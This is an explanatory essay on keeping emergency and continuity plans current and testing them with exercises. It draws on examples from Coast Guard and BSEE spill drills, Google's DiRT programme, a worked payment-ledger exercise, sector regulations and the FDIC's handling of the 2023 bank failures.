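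A test can cause the fault it is supposed to find. Bentley includes a formula for tests that leave a device broken. A trial move to the second data centre could also cause a fault if staff forgot to remove the temporary settings. The Missouri Office of Administration says exercises must never disrupt normal operations, which limits how realistic they can be.

### Reviewing the plan when something changes

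A company can correct its plan when a change makes it outdated, without waiting for a test to find the fault. NIST's draft guide called for "a living document", according to Route Fifty's *NIST seeks help in revising contingency planning guide* (2009). This is easier to achieve if the reminder to update the plan comes from a process that people already follow. The form that the personnel department completes when someone leaves could ask whether that person has a role in the plan. Engineers could answer a similar question before they replace a system, and buyers before they end a contract.

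Suppose 80% of the serious faults in the earlier example follow changes of this kind, and staff correct the plan on the same day. The rate of hidden faults then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. With a yearly test, the plan is broken about 5% of the time instead of 21%, and the cheapest interval between tests grows from ten weeks to about 23. Running fewer tests could easily save enough to cover the cost of the reviews.

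Reviews triggered by changes work less well if every small change triggers one. A large company may alter its systems hundreds of times a week, and engineers who have to answer the same question each time will soon tick "no" without reading it. It is better to trigger a review only when there is a change to one of a short list of people, systems and suppliers that the response depends on. These reviews also miss gradual changes, such as a ledger that grows a little every day until it takes too long to restore.

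### An owner and a deputy

A single named owner is less likely than a committee to ignore these reminders, but the owner also needs a deputy. If 15% of staff leave each year and the plan is checked yearly, the chance that the owner has left without anyone noticing is about 8% on an average day. The chance that both the owner and the deputy have left unnoticed is below 1%, provided they leave independently. The same calculation applies to the two people who can order a shutdown.

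A reorganisation may remove both the plan's owner and the deputy at once. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system of three identical sensors, of which at least two must work. Shared causes account for a tenth of the faults in each sensor, but for about 87% of the time that the system is out of order. By the same reasoning, a deputy from another department or site is a better backup than one who works beside the owner and reports to the same manager. The owner also needs the authority to make other departments correct their parts of the plan.

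### Expiry dates

Each phone number, delegation of authority and supplier contract in a plan can have its own expiry date, after which it shows up as overdue and its owner receives a warning until somebody confirms it again. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year, and it wants each person's entry to be wrong no more than 2% of the time, it should confirm the entry about every three months (2 × 0.02 / 0.16 = 0.25 years).

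A busy employee can renew an entry without checking it, so it helps to ask for something she can learn only by doing the check, such as what time the person answered the phone or how long the last restoration took. Expiry should only trigger a warning. A deputy's authority to stop payments, for example, must not lapse because somebody forgot to renew it.

### Short plans, separate lists and offline copies

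A shorter plan contains fewer statements that can become false, and staff are more likely to check it. Few people would willingly check a document as long as BP's plan for the Gulf even once a year. It also helps to keep parts that go out of date at different rates in separate documents. The main text can assign tasks to roles, such as "the duty engineer", while a one-page list gives the names and numbers. Staff can then replace the list every month without revising the main text. If the same phone number also appears in five appendices, staff will eventually miss one when they update it.

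A short plan can leave out details that an experienced engineer would skip but someone unfamiliar with the system may need. Technical procedures can go in separate instructions, each with its own owner, so that the engineers who change a system also update the steps for restoring it.

The company needs copies it can read when its network is down, either on paper or on a device that stays off the network. Each extra copy can also go out of date, so a few copies with a version date on every page are safer than one in every desk drawer, especially if whoever delivers the new version takes the old one away. A contact list that fits on a single sheet is quick enough to replace this way every month.

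### Protected time

All this work takes time that would otherwise go to launches and customer requests. A manager can protect some of that time by putting it on the staff rota like a night shift, so that anyone who wants the hours for other work has to find a replacement. Short sessions may be less likely to be cancelled than long ones, because dropping a 15-minute session frees far less time than dropping a full-day exercise.

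Randomised trials support frequent practice, at least for resuscitation. The argument for owners, change-triggered reviews and expiry dates rests more on arithmetic and practitioners' advice, but a company can easily collect its own evidence. It could record how many wrong entries each monthly check finds, how long they had been wrong, and how many of the planned hours people spent on the plan. If the checks keep finding no errors, the company can make them less frequent. If they keep finding entries for people who left six months ago, the personnel department is probably not passing on the names of leavers.

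## Which exercises show whether a plan works?

The arithmetic on test intervals assumed that a test finds every serious fault, but real checks vary widely in how much they find. A reviewer can spot a missing phone number by reading the plan, but someone has to call the listed numbers to discover that one rings in an empty office. More demanding checks find more faults, but they also cost more and can cause some harm.

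| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Typical cost | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing sections, contradictions, expired contracts | Whether anyone can carry out the steps | A few hours | False reassurance |
| Tabletop exercise | Disputes over authority, forgotten tasks | Dead phone numbers, broken equipment, slow work | Half a day for each person named in the plan | False reassurance |
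| Functional exercise | Slow calls, poor decisions, missing records | Whether equipment works on site | A day or more for the response team | Staff leave their normal work |
| Full-scale exercise | Faulty equipment, long journeys, blocked access | Tasks too dangerous to rehearse | Weeks or months of planning | Injury, damage, disruption |
| Deliberate fault in a live system | Dependencies that nobody knew about | Disasters too harmful to create | Many engineers for several days | A real outage |

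In a functional exercise, staff make the calls, take the decisions and fill in the forms, but they don't move heavy equipment. A company can hold any of these exercises without telling responders the date. Doing so tests whoever is on duty, rather than a picked team that has had a week to prepare.

### What paper and discussion can show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Vessel Response Plans* describes how the US Coast Guard checks the plans that ships must have for oil spills, fires and wrecks. Reviewers use a checklist to confirm, for example, that each plan names a contact ashore and the contractors who would clean up oil or fight a fire. The programme cost about $1.7 million in 2019 and covered about 3,000 plans, or less than $600 per plan.

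In April 2017 the Coast Guard began sending some owners an imagined salvage or firefighting emergency. Each owner has five working days to say in writing which tugs and crews it would send. Vogt, the rear admiral in charge of response policy, reported that the Coast Guard had found 58 of these checks satisfactory. By December 2019 it had completed 71 checks, covering about 2% of all plans. But according to GAO, officials only compared each reply with the plan and did not test whether the tugs and crews could do the work, so an owner could pass by repeating an error in its plan.

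The car carrier *Golden Ray* capsized off Georgia in September 2019, and rescuers saved all 24 people on board. A fire broke out within about five hours, but a vessel able to fight it arrived only 31 hours after the ship capsized. The owner later rejected the wreck-removal proposal from the salvage company named in its plan and got permission to hire another. A reviewer could have confirmed that the plan named a salvage company without learning that the owner would not want to use that company.

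A tabletop exercise also takes little staff time. Eight people who meet for four hours use 32 hours, and they may discover that two managers each expect the other to call the regulator. Its main weakness is that people can say in ten seconds what would take them three hours to do. If an engineer says "we restore the backup", the discussion usually moves on without anyone checking whether the backup is readable.

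### The Coast Guard's unannounced drills

The U.S. Coast Guard also tests spill plans by arriving at a ship or an oil terminal without warning. Its *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026), an order to local units, sets the current rules. For most oils, the operator must have a floating barrier, called a boom, in place within one hour and skimmers within two, and equipment still on the quay doesn't count.

*Coast Guard Drills*, a notice from the local industry group CAER, reprints a message from a Coast Guard lieutenant near Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Over two years, his unit had run full-scale unannounced exercises at two facilities, and both failed because the spill contractor arrived on time but could not get its equipment into the water quickly enough. He asked facilities not to rely on the contractor's word "at a meeting or tabletop exercise".

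Two failures in two tests are weak evidence about the national failure rate. If one facility in five would fail, the chance that the first two tested both fail is 4%, so the rate around Baton Rouge was probably higher than one in five. But the two sites were on the same river and may have used the same contractor, in which case they count as little more than one test. The Coast Guard's orders set quotas for exercises but do not give a pass rate. A national rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because officers may allow extra time when conditions are difficult.

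The U.S. Coast Guard's quotas for fiscal year 2026 add up to about 140 exercises, with no more than four for any local unit. Even if every exercise involved a ship, the Coast Guard would test fewer than one in twenty of the 3,000 ship plans. *ALCOAST 453/24* (2024) exempts a ship that passes from further exercises for 36 months. If nobody checks the plan during that time, and it develops one serious fault every two years on average, it has a 78% chance of containing at least one by the end (1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78).

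The drills also leave out large spills. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 101/17* (2017) limits the drills to an "average most probable discharge", the kind of spill that operators should expect most often. It also forbids units from running several exercises at once to strain a spill contractor, because the Coast Guard has no legal authority to do so. A facility that passes has therefore shown that it can handle a small spill when nobody else needs help. The drills cannot show whether a contractor could serve all its clients in one disaster, the same weakness that Swanson and colleagues pointed out in shared recovery sites.

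### What offshore operators got wrong

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulates safety at US offshore oil wells. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) summarises 28 exercises from 2018 and 2019, 17 functional and 11 full-scale. Many things went well. For instance, operators warned the authorities on time, and key members of the response teams reached their posts promptly.

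The failures were often mundane. Some responders let the first alert go to voicemail because they thought the unfamiliar number was a spam call. BSEE also told operators to keep accurate lists of the people authorised to start a response, which suggests that some lists were wrong. A reviewer could have found an outdated list by phoning the people on it, but probably wouldn't have discovered that responders ignored unfamiliar numbers, because a colleague calling in office hours would have used a number they recognised.

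Crews found other faults only by trying to use their equipment. In one exercise, shallow water interfered with the equipment listed in the plan. In another, the operator simulated a power cut and could no longer use its underwater robot, which had no backup power, to work the blowout preventer (the valve assembly that seals a well). Teams dealing with older wells sometimes struggled to find accurate records of them.

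BSEE does not give a pass rate, and the watchdog group POGO complains in *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities* that the regulator published lessons instead of an account of what happened. The complaint is fair, because a reader cannot tell whether one company or ten missed the alert. BSEE's summary is still good evidence of the kinds of fault an unannounced exercise can find.

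Full-scale exercises can take far longer to prepare than to run. Government and industry spent almost two years planning a three-day exercise in New Orleans, according to *Lessons Learned from 2002 Spill of National Significance (SONS) Exercise* (Zukowski, Brolin and colleagues, 2003). Even when a well-planned exercise reveals that a tool is missing, somebody still has to pay for it.

Norway's drills are more realistic than those of most countries. PCCI's *Emergency Response Exercise Best Practice* (2015), a review by an American consultancy for BSEE, reports that the Norwegian government allows companies to spill oil on purpose during exercises, under controlled conditions. Crews can then see how much oil their skimmers actually collect, which BP's calculations for the Gulf badly overestimated. The spills cause some pollution, so this method suits a small oil spill much better than a release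 of toxic gas.

### Google's deliberate disasters

Google deliberately breaks its own systems in its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, engineers responsible for keeping Google's services running founded the programme in 2006, partly because an emergency is much easier to analyse when it isn't real. The scenario for one of the first tests, in 2007, was a zombie invasion of a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, explained in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that zombies go after people, so the exercise tested the staff more than the machines.

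*Weathering the Unexpected* (Communications of the ACM, 2012), Krishnan's own account, describes how Google's tests grew. At first, teams only had to write tests that were safe and disrupted nothing, and some were not very useful. Google later switched off the servers that held its source code and found that several critical functions had no second copy. After engineers fixed those, the organisers shut down a data centre to simulate an earthquake near the company's Californian headquarters.

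Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their desktop computers. The organisers had assumed an earthquake would also cut off the headquarters, so they disconnected it, and those services failed as well. The outage also broke the login system, which locked most teams out of their computers. Offices abroad were supposed to take over, but engineers could redirect the alerts to them only through a system affected by the outage. A backup of the system for approving internal requests worked, but everyone who could approve important requests was at the headquarters.

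Google's emergency communications plan failed more simply. In the first exercise, only one person found the document and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, but the line held only 40 callers. During another call, someone put the call on hold, and everyone else heard the hold music. Each attempt got far enough to reveal the next fault, so a single exercise would have misled Google about how much remained to fix.

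In another test, a Google data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and buy a large amount of diesel without the people who usually approved spending. A reviewer would have seen no fault in Google's written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. They found a colleague willing to put the whole six-figure sum on his own credit card.

DiRT takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the harm, specialists from several departments review each test beforehand, and every test needs a plan for undoing it. A central team watches all the tests and can reverse them. A team can skip a test if engineers already know its service would fail, since breaking it would teach them nothing, but it can't skip one by claiming that the service would pass.

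Krishnan has an interest in presenting DiRT as a success, but she reports enough embarrassing failures to be credible. Google also has advantages other firms lack, including many data centres that can take over from one another. A bank with one payment system would have to start with a copy, and Krishnan warns that a copy may differ from the real system and give unrealistic results. A chemical works cannot release chlorine to test its alarms, but it can forbid office email during a drill or send the site manager home.

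Large tests also work best when teams have already dealt with the simple faults, so a firm that has never restored a backup should do that before it simulates an earthquake. Krishnan recommends continuously testing routine functions, such as whether one server takes over from another. *10 Years of Crashing Google* (Krishnan, 2015) lists automated failures and reviews of past incidents among the things that Google built up around its tests.

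### One exercise from beginning to end

Suppose the payment processor from the first section promises to restore its ledger within 18 hours, but nobody has tried a restore for two years. The continuity manager chooses the loss of the ledger as her scenario, since staff already deal with smaller incidents every week. She follows the method that *A Sticky Situation* (Dietrich and Marineau, 2010) describes for the Coast Guard, in which the organisers read the operator's plan and its history, then base the scenario on the quantities in the plan. In an exercise like this, the organisers could have asked BP to produce the vessels on which its promised recovery rate depended.

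The team restores a copy of the ledger on separate servers, so real payments are not affected. The organiser writes down the targets beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The responders don't know the date, and the head of operations and the engineer who built the ledger must stay away and answer no questions. Every message begins with the word "exercise", and one manager can stop everything if a real incident occurs.

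The observers wear badges and may not help. In some of BSEE's large exercises, operators mistook the regulator's evaluators for participants, which caused delays. BSEE also sometimes saw people coach the responders too much. Dietrich and Marineau still want the government's team to remember how stressful a surprise exercise is for the person in charge of the site, and observers can be courteous without helping with the response.

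The exercise starts at 22:00 on a Tuesday, and the observers record these times:

| Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority orders a halt to payments | 20 minutes | 55 minutes |
| The engineer isolates the ledger | 15 minutes after the order | 10 minutes |
| The ledger runs at the second site | 18 hours | 23 hours |
| The restored data are recent enough | No more than 15 minutes lost | 12 minutes lost |

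The processor has failed two of its four targets, including the one that matters most to the shops, and the after-action review has to explain why. The deputy missed three calls because his phone silences unknown numbers at night. The restoration would have taken 17 hours, but it stopped for another six because only the absent engineer had the key to the encrypted backups. A finding such as "communication should improve" would be useless because nobody could tell later whether it had.

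Each fault then becomes a corrective action with an owner, a deadline and a way to prove the work is done. The head of infrastructure must give two more engineers access to the key by the end of the month, and each must use it to open a real backup while an auditor watches. The deputy must set his phone to ring whenever the monitoring centre calls, and the centre must reach him at 3 a.m. on a date he doesn't know.

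Three months later the manager repeats the failed parts with a different engineer on duty. The deputy answers at once and the engineer opens the backups in ten minutes, but the restoration takes 19 hours because the ledger has grown. The company has fixed both faults but still misses its target, so it has to buy faster equipment or tell the shops that a recovery may take longer than it promised.

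### Where the work usually stops

An exercise reduces the danger only if somebody fixes the faults it reveals. Suppose, for illustration, that observers notice 80% of the faults, the review correctly explains 80% of those, staff complete 80% of the resulting actions, and 80% of the completed actions work. The company then removes only about 41% of the faults (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Public data on unfinished corrective actions are too scarce to show which step fails most often across industries.

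Krishnan reports that Google had fixed "several" of the problems from its earthquake test by the next one, so some seem to have remained open even with hundreds of people involved in the exercise. At Baton Rouge, the second facility failed for the same reason as the first, which suggests that the lesson had not reached its staff or that they had not acted on it. The lieutenant's message to all the local facilities was a sensible response, and a company with several sites could send a similar message to all of them after every exercise.

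The staff who must fix the faults found in an exercise are usually the engineers who fell behind on their normal work during it. A launch or an audit can easily take up the time they need for the fixes. Reserving that time when the company schedules the exercise would help. If the exercise takes the team 200 hours, for instance, the manager might set aside another 200 in the following month.

Retests are easy to skip because the action already looks complete on a spreadsheet. In the Coast Guard, a repeat exercise in the same fiscal year as a failure does not count towards a unit's quota. This rule stops a unit from meeting its quota by visiting one bad facility four times, but it also gives busy units little reason to check that a facility has improved. PCCI's review treats testing the same weakness again in a later exercise as good practice, and several of the programmes it examined distinguish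 lessons that someone has identified from lessons the organisation has learned.

A company can cheaply track whether it fixes the faults an exercise finds, for example by reporting to its board how many actions are overdue, how old the oldest one is, and how many faults recurred in the next exercise. If it reported only the number of completed actions, staff would have an incentive to close the easy ones first and write off the difficult ones as "accepted risks".

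### Did drills save Morgan Stanley's staff?

The investment bank Morgan Stanley is the best-known example of a company whose drills seem to have worked. *A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2012) reports that the bank had 3,700 employees at work on 20 floors of the World Trade Center's South Tower on 11 September 2001, and that all but six got out before the tower collapsed. Richard Rescorla, its head of security, had drilled them in evacuating since a truck bomb exploded there in 1993.

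Other accounts give about 2,700 employees in the tower and as many as 13 deaths, including Rescorla's own. On either count, more than 99% survived. But Morgan Stanley's offices were below the floors that the aircraft struck, and NIST, which investigated the collapse, estimated that about 99% of the people below the impact in the two towers escaped. At that rate, we would expect about 37 deaths among 3,700 people, or 27 among 2,700. On this rough comparison, the drills and the decision to leave early saved between 14 and 31 lives.

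That would still justify the time spent on stair drills, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the drills from that of other advantages, such as the quarter of an hour or so that staff in the South Tower had to start leaving after the first aircraft hit the other tower. Some of the dead were probably security staff who had stayed to help others, so it would be wrong to count their deaths as failures of the evacuation. The case is much stronger evidence for evacuation drills than for other kinds of exercise, such as a tabletop exercise about ransomware.

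### How good is the rest of the evidence?

Exercises find faults, and repairing a fault helps a company if it ever needs that part of the plan. It is harder to establish how much exercises improve the response to a real disaster. Participants often say afterwards that they feel better prepared, but the RIMS survey suggests that leaders easily overestimate their readiness. An exercise can also lower participants' confidence by revealing a real weakness, so a good exercise could look bad in a survey of how prepared they feel.

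Tests of performance are more convincing. Moll and colleagues' trial with ambulance staff is good evidence for short, frequent practice, but its final test was also a simulation. The trial covered a small team doing a familiar task, so it does not show that a yearly exercise would help a company's directors in a crisis they had never imagined.

Lower cyberattack losses among firms with tested plans, which insurers and security vendors sometimes point out, don't by themselves show that testing works. Firms choose whether to test, and careful firms probably do many other things well. Suppose 1,000 firms are attacked. Half are careful and lose £1 million each, and half are careless and lose £3 million each, whether or not they have tested their plans. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones have tested, the firms that tested lose £1.4 million on average and the rest lose £2.6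 million, even though testing has no effect.

The 500 firms with tested plans then consist of 400 careful firms and 100 careless ones, and their average loss is £1.4 million. The other 500 firms lose an average of £2.6 million. The firms with tested plans lose 46% less, although testing had no effect in this example. Such a comparison can also understate the benefit of testing, because firms that expect to be attacked may test more often and then suffer worse attacks.

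Comparing firms of the same size and trade would remove some of this bias, but not differences in how careful the firms are. A company with 40 similar sites could do better by randomly choosing 20 to hold exercises this year and having the rest hold them next year. Between the two rounds, outside observers would give all 40 sites the same surprise test. This would cost little more than the exercises, and it would show whether they help people perform better in a test, though not in a real catastrophe.

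PCCI's list of good practice has a similar weakness. The consultancy drew on technical papers, guidelines, interviews and its own experience, and it recommends what well-regarded programmes do. Practitioners may well be right about what works, but many of them learned from the same guidelines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People also learn a great deal from real disasters. A manager at an energy company told Kunreuther's team that the company had created a bottleneck after Hurricane Rita in 2005 by sending all its repair crews to one area, and that this mistake helped it prepare for Hurricane Ike in 2008. A well-designed exercise might have revealed the problem before Rita.

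### Exercises that everyone passes

Critics object that exercises become rituals in which everyone knows the date, the best people come in for the day, and the organisers choose a scenario that the plan already covers. This worry is reasonable because the people who design an exercise often share a manager with the people who take part. The manager wants a good result, the participants want to finish, and nobody from outside has to see the report.

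Passing an exercise that nearly every plan passes is almost no evidence that a plan works. If half of all plans work, and all of the working plans and 95% of the broken ones pass, a pass raises the chance that a plan works only from 50% to 51%. Passing a harder exercise, which 90% of working plans and 20% of broken ones pass, would raise it to 82%. The harder exercise sometimes fails a working plan, but the company can find that out by looking at what caused the failure.

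Easy exercises still have some use, because new staff can meet the people they would work with in an incident and get help from colleagues. PCCI recommends training people before and even during an exercise, which is sensible if the aim is to teach them. But this spoils the exercise as a test, because the training may fix a fault only for that day. A company would do well to decide beforehand whether an exercise is meant to teach or to test, and to coach people only if it is meant to teach.

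Removing a person or a system makes an exercise harder with little extra effort. Google bars leaders and experts from some of its tests for this reason. The payment processor found the problem with its backup key only because one engineer was absent. The organiser could choose the absent person at random on the day, so that nobody can train a stand-in beforehand. Keeping the number of participants realistic has a similar effect. PCCI notes that Australian spill exercises usually involve far fewer people than American ones of a similar size, to match the small teams that would respond there.

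People will hide faults if a failure costs them their bonus. Krishnan says that an organisation has to accept failures as a way of learning and focus on repairing the fault instead of reprimanding the team. The organisation could still impose a serious penalty on a manager who fails the retest or leaves the fault unrepaired, but none for failing the first exercise.

Outside scorers have less reason to be generous. Every company operating in Britain's offshore oil and gas fields must hold a major spill exercise every three years, and the regulator evaluates it (Fraser and Coueslant, 2025, *CNOOC International's Exercise Mù Lóng*). But a regulator also approved BP's plan for the Gulf, and the Coast Guard has used the number of successfully completed exercises to measure its own performance, which gives it a reason to prefer a pass. A firm without a regulator could ask a competitor or a large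 customer to send observers. These observers would know the work, and a customer that depends on the plan would want to find its faults.

A company that has passed every exercise for five years should question whether the exercises are hard enough before it credits the staff. It could start by repeating the last scenario unannounced at night, without the two people who talked most the first time.

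## Which kinds of oversight keep plans current?

Managers who design their own exercises can make them as easy as they like, so someone who gains nothing from a pass should review the results. The board and internal auditors can do this from inside the company. Regulators, competitors and insurers can do it from outside, though some look much more closely than others.

### What a board can ask for

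Directors should ask for figures that staff can obtain only by testing and maintaining the plan, because reading it would tell them little about the company's readiness. The board of the payment processor, for example, might ask when staff last restored the ledger and how long it took, how many corrective actions are overdue, and how quickly each responder answers the phone at night. After the latest exercise, staff would report that the restoration took 19 hours instead of the promised 18, and a director could see the problem without technical knowledge.

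Average response times can mislead because they leave out people who never answer. If ten of twelve responders answer within five minutes, the average is excellent, but the response has still failed if the other two are the only engineers who can isolate the ledger. The board should ask for the names of those who did not answer.

A risk committee, a small group of directors who monitor the company's main risks, can also openly decide to accept a weakness. If faster equipment would cost the processor £2 million, the committee might reasonably tell the shops to expect a longer outage instead. The company then has a dated record of the decision, and the committee can reconsider it the following year.

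Internal auditors check the work of other departments and report to the board, usually through an audit committee. If a company has closed 40 corrective actions this year, an auditor can pick ten at random and test whether each one works. If three don't, about 12 of the 40 are probably faulty, though a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error. Auditors may not know enough about pipelines or databases to judge a response, so it helps to lend them an engineer from another site.

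A signed assurance is much weaker evidence than a test. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system that did not work properly, and many customers could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not properly checked whether the bank's main supplier was ready.

American directors also have a legal reason to ask questions. In 2015 ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company, caused an outbreak of listeria that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. But the legal standard is fairly low. Delaware judges ask whether directors made a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, and a board could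 probably meet that standard with a long quarterly report that no director questions.

US bank directors may now hear less from their regulators. Under a rule in force from 2 November 2026, examiners can report lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which require no corrective action and need not go to the board, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). The main test for a more serious finding is whether the weakness threatens the bank with material financial harm, which an out-of-date contact list rarely would. Directors who want to know about such problems will have to ask to see the observations.

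### What the sector rules demand

The main regimes differ in what counts as a test and in who decides whether the company has passed:

| Regime | Duty | Interval | Who judges | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Exercise the emergency plans on and off the site | Two years | Nuclear regulator on site, federal disaster agency off site | Correction, sometimes a repeat exercise, possible shutdown |
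| NERC CIP-008 (North American electricity) | Test the cyber incident-response plan | 15 months | The company, then outside auditors | Correction and fines |
| NERC CIP-009 | Test recovery plans and a sample of backup data | 15 months, with a live recovery exercise every 36 months for the most critical systems | The company, then outside auditors | Correction and fines |
| DORA (EU finance) | Test continuity, response and recovery plans for computer systems | Yearly and after major changes | The firm and its auditors, under a financial supervisor | Orders and penalties set by national law |
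| UK operational resilience | Keep important services within a maximum disruption | Continuous, with regular scenario tests | The firm's board, under its regulators | Orders and fines |
| US chemical-accident rules (2024 version) | Exercise the site's emergency response | Tabletop every three years, field exercise every ten | The operator | Fines |
| Seveso III (EU chemicals) | Review and test the site's emergency plan | Three years | The operator, with official inspections | New inspection within six months of a serious breach, possible closure |

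A utility can satisfy CIP-008 with a tabletop exercise, so it may comply for years without anyone calling the numbers on its contact list. CIP-009 is stricter because it requires staff to recover a system at some point in an environment like the real one. Both standards also require companies to update the plan within 60 days of a relevant change in roles or technology. NERC, which writes the standards, has revised both, mainly to accommodate virtual machines, and the federal energy regulator proposed to approve the new versions in September 2025.

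The British rules focus on results. A bank must identify its important services and set the longest disruption to each that customers and markets could tolerate. Since 31 March 2025, it has had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The limits take account of harm to outsiders, which NIST's method for choosing a recovery time leaves out. However, the bank sets the limits itself and mostly judges its own tests. The EU's DORA, which has applied since January 2025, also requires some large firms to undergo a simulated attack by skilled testers at least every three years.

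Regulators watch nuclear plants most closely. Besides the exercise every two years, each plant reports how often its staff classified an emergency, notified the authorities and recommended protective measures correctly and on time. The figure covers drills, exercises and real events over the previous two years. If it falls below 90%, the regulator inspects more closely. A plant that performed 184 of 200 such tasks correctly would score 92%, and five more failures would bring it below the threshold. A second indicator tracks how many key responders have recently taken part in a drill, so a plant can't keep using the same few experts. However, the plants score most of their own drills and could schedule easy ones to raise the average. Inspectors check a sample of the scores, which limits this but doesn't prevent it.

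### Looser rules and longer intervals

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed making performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor, according to an NRC release. The NRC adopted this approach for small and novel reactors in 2023. It gives plants more freedom in how they plan but requires them to show in drills that their staff can do what is needed. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped a final rule would reach the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

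Judging performance is better than judging documents, but it requires inspectors experienced enough to recognise a poor response. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC, and a White House budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

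The NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent committee of safety experts. It says the committee's reviews do not cover emergency preparedness outside the plant. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It removes a second opinion but keeps the main check, which is the disaster agency's evaluation of the offsite exercises.

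The chemical rules have changed direction several times. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened them in January 2017, following an order issued after a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013. According to the EPA, it tried to delay the changes that June, a court struck down the delay in 2018, and the agency rewrote the rule in 2019. The 2017 rule required a field exercise at least once every ten years, the 2019 version dropped that deadline, and the 2024 version restored it. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to change the exercise requirements again, along with those for outside audits and for explaining why a company has declined a safety recommendation.

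Mills and Brogdon's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (2026) says the EPA's proposal would rescind or significantly weaken many of the 2024 requirements. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) says the agency wants to reduce burdens and match the federal workplace-safety standard more closely. Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) objects that serious chemical incidents still happen across the country and that the rollback endangers workers, emergency crews and people living nearby.

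The repeated reversals are a problem even if the 2024 rule is too expensive. An operator who began planning a field exercise in 2017 spent money on a duty that the EPA relaxed two years later, while one who ignored the rule and waited saved that money. After two such cycles, sensible managers will delay complying with any new rule that the next administration might cancel.

The effect of a longer review interval can be hard to measure, as it was in health care. In 2019 the federal government began requiring nearly all hospitals and other providers paid by Medicare and Medicaid, except nursing homes, to review their emergency plans every two years instead of every year. It also cut the exercises required of outpatient clinics from two a year to one. Covid-19 arrived within months, and providers activated their emergency plans, which could count in place of a required exercise. Any effect of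 the longer interval was therefore hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic.

In the earlier examples, checking every two years instead of every year left the plan broken for over a third of the time and the contact list out of date for three-quarters of the time. A two-year review may be adequate for the text of a hospital's plan, but the contact list needs checking far more often than either version of the rule required.

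### How banks plan for their own failure

Large banks have to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the authorities could sell or wind up the bank in an orderly way if it failed. American banks file these plans under two sets of rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest groups to show the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) how the whole group could go through bankruptcy. A 2012 rule from the FDIC, which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, covers the insured bank within the group. The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) sets out these differences and the history of the bank-level rule.

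Under both sets of rules, a bank files a plan, and the regulators review it and send comments, which the bank addresses in its next plan. Under Dodd-Frank, the regulators can call a serious flaw a "deficiency". A bank that fails to fix one may have to hold more capital or stop growing, and eventually to sell parts of its business. The system relies on repetition because a bank's first plan is often poor and improves with each round of comments.

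In November 2018, the FDIC suspended the bank-level filings to rewrite the rule. It ended the suspension in January 2021 for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and 21 of them filed plans in December 2022. In March 2023, two large banks failed within three days of each other, and a third failed in May.

### What the plans were worth in 2023

The FDIC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, examined how ready it had been. The table draws on the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024):

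| Bank and date of failure | Its plan at the time | Likely first filing without the suspension | Final preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), 10 March | First plan, not fully reviewed | 2019 | 1 day |
| Signature Bank, 12 March | None, first due in June 2023 | 2021 | 2 days |
| First Republic, 1 May | Third plan, not fully reviewed | 2019 (its next filing) | 4 days |

FDIC officials called SVB's plan immature. It did not include a list of potential buyers for the whole bank or the amount of cash the bank would need in a crisis. The plan also reached the people who needed it too late. The FDIC has one division that plans for the failure of large banks and another with long experience of closing smaller ones. The FDIC had had SVB's plan since December, but staff in the second division did not receive it until 9 March, the day before the bank failed.

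The FDIC's own plans were worse than the banks'. Its typical timetable allowed about 90 days for final preparations. A senior official had warned publicly in November 2022 that a large regional bank would probably run out of cash and fail fast, but the guidance did not reflect this. Draft instructions from August 2022 still had gaps that staff had marked as critical and planned to fill at the next yearly review.

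The two divisions had split up their tasks in writing but had not recently rehearsed them together. In November 2022 the planning division held an exercise on Signature in which staff discussed three questions. A full simulation was still a proposal when the banks failed. During the failures, the divisions duplicated work and sent separate data requests to the same bank employees. Some staff didn't know who the executive lead was, which a single joint exercise would very likely have revealed.

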